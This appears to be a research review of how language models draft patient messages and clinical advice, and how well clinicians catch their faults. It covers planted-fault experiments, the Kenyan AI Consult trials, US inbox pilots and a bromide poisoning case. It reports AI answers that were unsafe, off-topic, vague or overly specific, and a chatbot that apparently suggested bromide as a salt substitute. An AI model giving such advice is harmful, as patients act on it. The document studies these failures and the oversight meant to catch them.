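*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios about people with cancer, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they normally would. They then edited draft replies from GPT-4, without knowing the drafts' source, until they would be willing to send them. Each doctor handled 26 questions, and 56 questions went to two doctors, for a total of 156 assessments.

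The doctors found 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation. In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), they saw a risk of severe harm if the patient received the draft unedited, and in one (0.6%) they saw a risk of death. The often-quoted 7% of unsafe drafts is therefore a share of assessments rather than drafts, and more than half of the drafts were assessed twice. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. Wrong medical facts were a less common cause of the risk.

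The edited replies stayed close to the drafts. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. By this measure, the edited replies did not differ detectably from the drafts but differed clearly from what the doctors had written alone. The drafts offered more education, self-care advice and backup plans than the doctors' own replies, but less often told the patient to come in or described what the clinician would do next. Two doctors who answered the same question agreed much more about content when they had a draft (kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.52).

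Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the case as well as its wording. If a doctor would have written "come in today" but sends a page of self-care advice after reading a draft, the draft has changed the patient's care. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Two people who edit the same 169 words will produce similar replies whatever they think of the case, and a doctor may leave a harmless paragraph in place because deleting it takes effort. The paper also doesn't report how many of the harmful drafts were still harmful after editing, so readers can't tell how well review worked.

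### Four planted faults

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital network, tested review directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

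- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice about Covid-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a generic reply about stomach viruses, when the patient was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

Twenty physicians reviewed AI-generated replies to patient portal messages, including four faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. For each one, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the fault adequately, according to the medical news service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and that only one physician dealt with all four.

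Some physicians also edited a draft without correcting its fault. At least 13 missed each fault, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else. A hospital that counts edited drafts as properly reviewed would include these drafts.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use. Those opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted fault. But they mean a hospital can't judge how well review is working by asking reviewers whether they think the drafts are safe.

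### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

A reviewer can see a false statement on the page but has to think of a missing warning unprompted. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, say that missing content can be harder to spot, though they are discussing AI-written notes of clinic visits. Their experiment with draft replies offers little support for this. Fifteen of the 20 physicians did not notice that ketoacidosis was missing. The average miss rate was about two thirds, so roughly 13 physicians, on average, must have missed each of the other three faults. A difference of two physicians in 20 could easily be due to chance.

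Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) interpret the result the same way in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, saying that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. Four drafts are too few to settle the question, because they differed in subject and difficulty as well as type of fault. The types of fault also overlap. The ketoacidosis draft left out an emergency and was also overly specific, since it treated the illness as a stomach virus.

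Clinicians catch more omissions when they can compare a text with its source. In *CARE*, a preliminary study of 75 reviews, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians checking AI summaries of medical documents noticed 50.4% of the omissions without help. Fox and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound for checking replies to patients. A clinician checking a summary can compare it with the original line by line, but a doctor checking a reply has no document that lists everything it should contain, because some of that information is in the patient's record and some is known only to the doctor.

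Language models that check other models' work have a much clearer weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, made 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single planted error. Eight versions of an automated checker scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, with ties counting as half. When the error was an omission, the range was only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A second model is therefore a poor safeguard against omissions, the kind of error most physicians missed in the ketoacidosis draft, at least if it is simply asked to look for problems.

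### What doctors change and what they leave

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, looked more closely at how clinicians edit drafts. Nine eye surgeons at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a chatbot that Indian patients had used. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change, for example to "remove the first sentence". This produced 432 answers.

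The surgeons changed 34 of 144 drafts (24%) when they edited directly and 51 of 144 (35%) when they gave instructions. Across both methods, they made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine changes of wording. One corrected draft had told patients that no needle goes into the eye. Another had told them not to eat for six hours before the operation. Cataract surgery usually needs only a local anaesthetic, and the surgeon said two hours was enough.

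Surgeons disliked hedging. One said that the answer to "Can I swim?" should be "no, not for the first month". They removed nearly every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor. They also cut surplus detail, which Dartmouth's editing-load measure would count as material to delete. The drafts they edited directly shrank from 356 to 264 characters on average.

Most of these changes probably helped, since "consult your doctor" doesn't help a patient who has just consulted one. But removing a hedge can make a vague answer overly specific. The question "Can I swim?" includes no information about the patient, and waiting a month may not be enough for someone whose eye is healing badly. One surgeon deleted a warning that medicines used during surgery might cause drowsiness, which would matter to a patient who planned to drive home.

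Some vague answers remained. When a patient asked about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one of the final answers was just to follow the doctor's instructions carefully. Sharma and colleagues don't say whether a surgeon wrote that answer or approved it.

The timings show why a busy doctor might not edit. The surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 to work from a draft, including drafts they left unchanged. When they changed a draft, they took 50 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from the unchanged drafts, which by subtraction took about 21 seconds each, not much longer than it takes to read them.

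### Automation bias and the fluent draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

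Unlike a mammogram rating, which is a single category, a draft reply is polished prose. The review describes fluent, confident language as a plausible cause of worse automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

There are still good reasons to expect doctors to approve a fluent draft that is vague or off-topic. Advice about rest and fluids, for example, is sound for a stomach virus. To realise that it doesn't fit a child with ketoacidosis, doctors have to put the draft aside, reread the message and work out their own answer, which is the work the draft was supposed to save them. Biro and Ratwani add that once a draft has named the expected diagnosis, doctors find it harder to consider less likely ones. They may also be less critical of a draft that agrees with what they already think. A stomach virus is far more common than ketoacidosis, so the draft probably matched many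 doctors' first guess.

The Indian surgeons described something similar. One draft said a patient could wash their hair a week after surgery. A surgeon who normally tells patients to wait two weeks left the sentence in because it was "not completely wrong", and reported editing only when they strongly disagreed. A vague draft seldom provokes strong disagreement because it makes few specific claims. But a specific number can also go unedited if it is close to what the doctor would have said, as in this example.

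People monitor a system less closely when it is usually right, which can make them miss more of its errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors in their experiment became less watchful for this reason, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If faults are rarer in everyday use, doctors may be even less alert to them.

Clinicians do reject many bad drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's patient portal. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among those they discarded. Missed escalations and missing safety-net advice were slightly more common in the used drafts. This is consistent with clinicians overlooking subtle omissions, but the differences were about one percentage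 point or less, and the model found only 36 errors of any kind in the used drafts. Its error labels matched a physician's on only half of a 100-message sample.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports that warnings next to each suggestion may protect them better.

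### How many unsafe replies might remain

The oncology and primary care results can be combined into a rough estimate of the risk that remains after review. If 7% of drafts are unsafe and reviewers miss two thirds of those:

0.07 × 2/3 ≈ 0.047

Of every 1,000 drafts, 70 would be unsafe. Doctors would correct about 23 of them and send the other 47, so about 4.7% of the replies patients received would still be unsafe.

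The two figures come from different studies, and nobody has measured both in the same group of doctors. The 7% is based on oncologists' opinions of GPT-4's answers to invented questions. The two-thirds figure comes from testing primary care physicians with four planted faults, one of them a spelling mistake. The calculation assumes that doctors miss unsafe drafts in practice as often as they missed the planted faults. It also assumes that they use every draft, but clinicians in live pilots ignore most of them.

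Even without these problems, the result would be imprecise. Eleven assessments out of 156 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 12%. If 4% of drafts were unsafe and doctors caught half of them, 2% of replies would remain unsafe. If 12% were unsafe and doctors missed three quarters, 9% would. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one would probably produce fewer unsafe drafts. But doctors might then check less carefully, so the share of unsafe replies could fall less than the share of unsafe drafts.

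### Doctors make mistakes without drafts too

The 4.7% is also hard to judge without knowing how often doctors' replies are unsafe when they write without drafts. Biro and colleagues had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have mistaken it for a stomach virus even without the draft. The experiment shows how often review failed, but not how often the draft caused the failure. In Dennstädt and colleagues' comparison, other doctors judged 13% of specialists' own answers potentially harmful.

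Sharma and colleagues did include an unaided group, which performed worse. Other surgeons from the study, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch, seven to those edited directly and five to those edited by instruction. The answers that began as drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. This may be partly because the surgeons put less effort into their unaided answers, which averaged only 90 characters, about a quarter as long as the others. The raters could also have guessed from the length which answers began as drafts. The questions were routine and concerned one operation, so the result may not apply to messages in which an emergency is easy to miss.

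Most of the evidence on draft replies has similar limits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of them simulations, with widely varying methods. In one of these, retina specialists answered questions alone and with GPT-4's help. The assisted answers received higher overall quality ratings than the specialists' own answers or the chatbots'.

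No real patient was waiting for the answer in any of the review experiments with planted faults. A doctor who knows the patient may notice that a draft doesn't fit, and one who is legally responsible for the reply may read it more carefully. But doctors working through a real inbox get interrupted and tired, and volunteers who know that researchers will examine their edits may be unusually attentive. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

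In a larger experiment with more encouraging results, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) asked 101 American physicians to write management plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. The physicians did better when they could use GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But they often left out useful actions that the model had suggested, and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' own recommendations, so a doctor who cuts actions from a sound plan may add to the most common type of severe error. However, these physicians wrote their own plans and consulted the model in a separate chat, so they may have relied on it less than if they had started from a finished draft.

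## What has been observed in real use

Clinics and hospitals have used language models in patient care since 2023, usually with a clinician deciding what to do with the output. The most detailed evidence comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where doctors who reviewed records found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of them. More than half of that advice reached the clinicians' final notes. A later trial of a redesigned tool found no clear effect on patients' recovery. In American pilot programs where models drafted replies to patients, clinicians did not use most of the drafts. The evidence on people who follow a chatbot's advice without a clinician consists mainly of individual cases, which can show how an answer leads to harm but not how often.

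### Advice on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinical officer pressed it, GPT-4o read the visit notes and commented on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment. As with a draft reply, the model wrote new advice about a patient it couldn't examine, and a clinician decided whether to use it. This was not strictly question answering, because nobody typed a question.

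*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. A panel of Kenyan doctors compared the clinician's first note, the model's comments and the final note. They judged that the advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and that only one response was unrelated to the patient's problem. Invented or misread details appeared in 3.4%. For example, the model misread "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

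The panel considered recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Only 14 responses had failed the question about guidelines, so at least 101 of these had passed it. Advice can follow the guideline for the disease in the notes and still be potentially harmful, because the patient may have a different disease. The most common faults were unsuitable medicines (54 cases) and failure to mention a serious alternative diagnosis (37). One response with a major gap in reasoning discussed a 28-year-old woman's pain in the lower right abdomen without suggesting a pregnancy test, which could mean missing a pregnancy outside the womb.

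Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. The panel also had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' first notes (37%), far more than about the model's advice. After reading the advice, clinicians removed the risk completely in 67 of these cases and partly in another 51. The abstract describes the risk as fully mitigated in all 118 cases (8.0% of visits), but the detailed results show that it was completely removed in only 67 (4.6%).

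Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but reduced the risk in only 22% of the notes that contained a risk. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. The gap may be smaller than it looks. They re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls. In most, the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's first note. That treatment could appear in the final note even if the clinician had ignored the model.

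Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients who had received harmful advice and found no bad outcomes. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if none of 67 patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 4.5%, and a patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in Penda's records. The study also had no comparison group of visits without the tool.

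The choice of reviewers may matter as much as the sample. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team had earlier checked 100 random cases from the same version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, 100 cases would include about eight harmful responses, and would almost never include none by chance. Penda's team probably used a more lenient standard than the outside doctors.

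### A redesigned tool and a randomised trial

Clinicians made no change in response to the model's advice in 62% of the visits. In 362 visits, they kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background and check each stage of a visit automatically. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

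Korom and colleagues, who included staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Penda's safety reports contained no case where the advice had actively caused harm.

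These doctors rated the care from clinicians' notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise these ratings even if patients get much the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether patients recovered better with the redesigned tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, and a missed diagnosis or other safety event. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94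 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

The trial suggests that the tool is unlikely to greatly increase or reduce treatment failure. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. The abstract describes the assistance as safe, but according to the paper, the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms. Detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

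The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 42 (4.2%) somewhat unsafe, unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since the experts had rated 918 alerts safe, at least 634 of the unjustified decisions must have concerned safe advice. Clinicians therefore seem to have rejected good advice, in whole or in part, more often than they blocked bad advice. These clinics had regular audits and good digital records, so the results may not apply to places with less support.

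### Draft replies that clinicians mostly left unused

Hospitals in the United States have tested language models on messages from patients. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, added a feature that shows a draft reply under the patient's message. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. The rate was 15% for doctors and other prescribers in primary care, and 44% for clinical pharmacists. The 20% is an average across clinicians, regardless of how many messages each one answered. Of all the drafts available, clinicians used about one in seven.

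Other hospitals had similar results. Hu and colleagues identified seven studies of drafts in live use, all with GPT-4 in Epic's software, and report that average use was no higher than 20%. In one of these pilots, however, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up period that also included nurses, though clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later review by the same research group, covers 35 studies of AI-written drafts and also reports low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for editing.

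Low use limits the harm from bad drafts. Combining the oncology and error-catching experiments gave a rough estimate that 4.7% of replies would be unsafe if clinicians used every draft. If they use one in seven, unsafe drafts would account for about seven replies per 1,000. The real figure could be lower, because clinicians probably reject the worst drafts more often than good ones. It could also be higher, because a doctor who reads a draft and then writes a new reply may still adopt the draft's assessment of the case. Neither the Stanford study nor a similar pilot at the University of California San Diego measured whether patients came to harm.

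Clinicians may also rely on drafts more when they don't know the patient well. A doctor in the San Diego pilot reported using them mainly when covering for colleagues, because replies to unfamiliar patients needed less tailoring. This is one doctor's comment, but such use is risky because a doctor who doesn't know the patient is also less likely to notice that a plausible draft doesn't fit.

### More reading and longer replies

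At Stanford, the time from opening a message to sending the reply did not change detectably, although hospitals had hoped that drafts would save time. In surveys, clinicians nonetheless reported a lower mental workload and less exhaustion after the pilot than before it. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

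The San Diego pilot had a stronger design. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 doctors to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared these doctors with 70 colleagues who never got drafts. With drafts available, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. Their replies were 17.9% longer, but their writing time did not change significantly.

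Doctors spent only a few extra seconds reading per message. Some of that time may have gone to careful checking, but they also had two texts to read, so the increase doesn't show that they checked the drafts well. Replies typically grew by only about eight or nine words.

### Drafts that miss the question

Several doctors complained that drafts recommended a visit when the patient needed an answer. One San Diego doctor said the drafts "always recommended scheduling an appointment", although many of the clinic's patients had several illnesses and needed urgent help. Another doctor liked these recommendations because they eased the pressure to handle everything by message. A visit is sometimes the right answer, so advice to book one is vague only if it doesn't say why or how soon.

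Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full a draft reply to a patient with elbow pain, along with the doctor's own reply. The draft said that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary and that "we can determine that during your appointment". The doctor also wanted to see the patient, but explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a fall or a blow, and that an examination should come first. Only the doctor's reply answered the patient's question, and it kept just the first sentence of the draft, which was about the patient's knee.

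In another example, a patient taking a drug that had led to weight loss mentioned that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose. The draft included an offer to prescribe that dose, followed by a recommendation to book an appointment to discuss the change. The doctor was worried about the dose's strength and side effects, and asked the patient's opinion before agreeing to anything. Even with the recommended appointment, the draft was overly specific because the offer came before anyone had decided whether the dose was suitable.

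Stanford's clinicians described similar faults. Of 18 survey comments on the drafts' relevance, nine were negative and eight positive. One clinician wrote that the drafts often failed to reflect the question and were "sometimes way off" and "often vague."

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) provides numbers for these complaints. Two primary care doctors at Ohio State University assessed 201 GPT-3.5 drafts of replies to real patients' messages. The hospital had already revised the model's instructions several times. For each draft, the doctors recorded strengths and weaknesses in five parts of medical communication, and a draft could have both in the same part.

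| Part of the reply | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 43.3% | 17.4% |
| Setting out next steps | 36.3% | 19.4% |
| Asking for information | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| Giving information | 21.4% | 44.3% |
| Responding to emotion | 4.5% | 8.5% |

The drafts had more weaknesses in content than in courtesy. Of the 89 drafts with a weakness in giving information, at least one of the doctors said that 58 (29% of all the drafts) didn't address what the patient wanted to know. This was the most common reason. Plainly wrong information was much less common and appeared in 21 drafts. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood.

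These rates don't describe patients' messages in general, because the hospital chose the messages for variety and took them from the inboxes of only six clinicians. The model was also older than the one used at Stanford and San Diego, and had no access to earlier notes or messages. Some questions only make sense with an earlier conversation, so access to it would probably prevent part of the problem. But the two doctors, who also saw only the message and the draft, could usually tell what the patient was asking.

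The doctors said they would use at least part of about half the drafts, even though nearly three quarters of them all had a weakness. Hospitals therefore can't treat frequent use as proof of quality. Two of the six clinicians in the Ohio State pilot left early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool, saying that reviewing and editing the drafts increased their mental workload.

### Bromide in place of salt

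People who ask a public chatbot medical questions have no clinician to discard a bad answer. Doctors at the University of Washington described the best-documented case of physical harm in a medical journal in August 2025. AI Incident Database's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carries an abridged copy of their report.

BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet after reading that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by replacing salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause bromism, a form of poisoning that affects the mind. Bromism was a common reason for psychiatric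 admissions in the early 20th century.

The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, according to El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), citing the journal. Laboratory tests can register bromide as chloride, which may explain why his chloride reading was above normal even though he was avoiding chloride. His doctors did not make the diagnosis from the results until they learned about the bromide, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

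Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. Illingworth reports in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* that his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

The man's doctors never saw his ChatGPT conversation, so nobody outside OpenAI can verify what advice he received. When the doctors asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't establish what he typed, whether he received a warning, or whether he asked about bromide first.

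If his account is right, the answer was dangerously off-topic. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning products, but the man wanted something to eat. If he mentioned his diet, the model failed to account for it. If he asked only what could replace chloride, a safe answer would have included a question about the purpose or a statement that bromide is not a food. Either way, a pharmacist would probably also have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride, since the usual advice about salt concerns sodium.

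Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say users should not rely on its output as their only source of information. A spokesperson also said the company was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. A general reminder like this might not have helped the man, who had no symptoms when he asked and probably thought his question was about food.

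Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. In October 2026, Illingworth put it to four of them, along with five common health questions, and none suggested bromide. Illingworth thinks the answers still leave things out in ways the reader can't see. This was an informal test by one writer, who had to reconstruct the question's wording because the original conversation is not public. Developers may also have corrected this answer after the publicity, so the result doesn't show that chatbots now recognise the purpose of other unusual questions.

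### Test ranges without a patient

AI summaries in search results also reach people without review. The Guardian investigated Google's health summaries in January 2026, and one of its concerns was that they gave ranges for test results without accounting for the patient's context.

An accurate range can still mislead. Laboratories use different methods and set their own limits, and the right limits can depend on age, sex or pregnancy. A result within the range also doesn't always mean that the person is well. For instance, someone with advanced liver scarring can have normal liver enzymes. Someone who compares their result with the summary may conclude that they are healthy and cancel a follow-up appointment.

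An answer about liver test results is overly specific if it presents one set of numbers as though it applied to everyone. This is hard to fix in a search summary, because someone who types "normal liver test results" has given no age, symptoms or medical history, and a summary, unlike a chatbot, cannot ask for them. The safest summary would tell readers to use the range printed on their own report and ask the clinician who ordered the test what the result means for them.

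### What records and case reports can't show

The bromide case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed, that would be 300 people a week, and medical journals might still publish only a handful of cases a year. They could publish the same number if the rate were far lower. Counting articles doesn't help, because one striking case can produce dozens.

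Cases like this reach a journal only after several unlikely steps. The patient has to mention the chatbot, or a doctor has to ask about it. The doctor then has to connect the advice with the illness and take the time to write a report. The man with bromism didn't even mention the bromide at first. Doctors may never learn about the chatbot if the patient dies, recovers at home or feels too embarrassed to mention it.

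Published cases also over-represent unusual harms. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that doctors look for an explanation, but stomach bleeding in someone who takes warfarin and ibuprofen is common enough that they might not ask where the person got the idea to combine them. Harm from off-topic and vague answers is especially hard to trace because it often results from something the person didn't do. If a vague answer leads someone to wait three months with a symptom of cancer, the medical record will probably show only a late diagnosis.

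Even a well-documented case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The man already distrusted salt and liked to experiment, so he might have found bromide through a search engine. The Kenyan trial could address this problem because it randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. The Kenyan studies could also trace the model's advice to the final notes, since both were in the same computer system. With a public chatbot, the company has the conversation and a hospital may have a record of the outcome, but normally nobody can link the two.

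The benefits are just as poorly recorded. A chatbot may persuade someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the hospital will record only a heart attack treated in time. Because lawsuits and case reports leave such people out, they can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

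## Forms of clinician review and how they have been tested

A clinic that has clinicians check a chatbot's answers must decide which answers they read, and when. In the experiments on draft replies, a clinician read every answer before any patient could. The alternatives include sending only the riskier questions to a clinician, having the system collect facts while a clinician gives all the advice, and releasing every answer but auditing a sample later. The most detailed test of an alternative is *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), in which Google's chatbot interviewed actors playing patients and a physician approved the advice. The chatbot's work was rated higher than that of clinicians who followed the same rules, but the reviewing physicians' edits did little to improve its diagnoses.

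| Arrangement | What reaches the patient unreviewed | Main cost | Faults most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves every answer | Nothing | Clinician time for every answer, and a wait | Omissions in fluent drafts |
| Riskier questions go to a clinician | Answers to questions that look routine | Clinician time for some answers | Dangers the question doesn't mention |
| The system gathers facts and a clinician gives the advice | Questions and general information | Clinician time for every patient, and a wait | Faults in a proposed plan that the clinician accepts |
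| Clinicians audit a sample later | Everything | Clinician time for the sample | Any fault, for the patients who got those answers |

Strictly speaking, auditing alone isn't clinician review.

### A clinician approves every answer

A reviewer who reads the question alongside the draft answer could catch off-topic, vague or overly specific advice, but doctors in the experiment that planted faults in drafts missed about two thirds of the faulty ones.

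Clinicians spend more time on review as the number of messages grows. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, eye surgeons took an average of 28 seconds to deal with each draft. At that pace, 10,000 answers a day would take 78 hours, which is a full day's work for about ten clinicians. Most clinics would need more time, because the answers in the study were short, covered only one operation and didn't require opening a patient record.

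Starting from drafts also made the surgeons' answers more alike. Some surgeons welcomed this because a hospital wants its doctors to give the same date for a follow-up visit. But one surgeon would normally give different swimming advice to a rural patient, who may swim in a well, and a city patient, who may swim in a pool. A generic answer is vague for both patients, and a reviewer who makes only small edits is unlikely to tailor it to each.

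The telehealth company Alan tries to shorten the wait for review. Vedadi and colleagues report that a general practitioner must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and later reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Alan does not let Mo handle high-risk conversations. If patients can read a reply before the doctor has rated it, 15 minutes is soon enough to correct a diet plan but perhaps too late to correct advice to take a tablet immediately.

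### Riskier questions go to a clinician

Included Health (2026), an American healthcare company, describes a chatbot that sorts questions into standard, high-risk and emergency. It answers standard questions itself and passes riskier ones to clinicians. In a seven-week pilot, the company gave this version to half of its patients, and unnecessary handoffs to clinicians for standard questions fell by 65%. In its announcement, the company reports "a high level of safety" but not how many answers were harmful or how many dangerous questions the chatbot treated as standard.

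Staff also reviewed every clinical conversation daily during the pilot, so the 65% figure is not a 65% saving in clinicians' time. Included Health considers continuing review necessary because testing before launch doesn't find every question that the system puts in the wrong tier, according to its summary of the work.

A sorter can only use the information in the patient's question. Any sensible scheme should send "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?" to a clinician, but "Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" looks routine, and a patient on warfarin may not know that it matters. Participants in the British trial often left out facts like this. Sorting therefore works best on dangers the patient has already recognised. If a question looks routine, an off-topic or overly specific answer to it reaches the patient without clinician review.

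One remedy is to choose what clinicians review by type of use instead of by individual message, so that they see every question about a medicine, however harmless it sounds. *Risk stratified governance for clinical LLM use* describes a framework in the journal BMJ Health & Care Informatics that takes this approach, with four tiers of use and more oversight as the potential harm rises.

ASHABot, another system that Vedadi and colleagues describe, serves community health workers in India, who get only a few weeks of training. When the chatbot can't answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that the system can reuse. This handles gaps in the chatbot's information well, but it doesn't catch answers that are confident and wrong.

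### How guardrailed AMIE withholds advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that interviews patients by text. Its guardrailed version must not give individual medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle changes for that patient.

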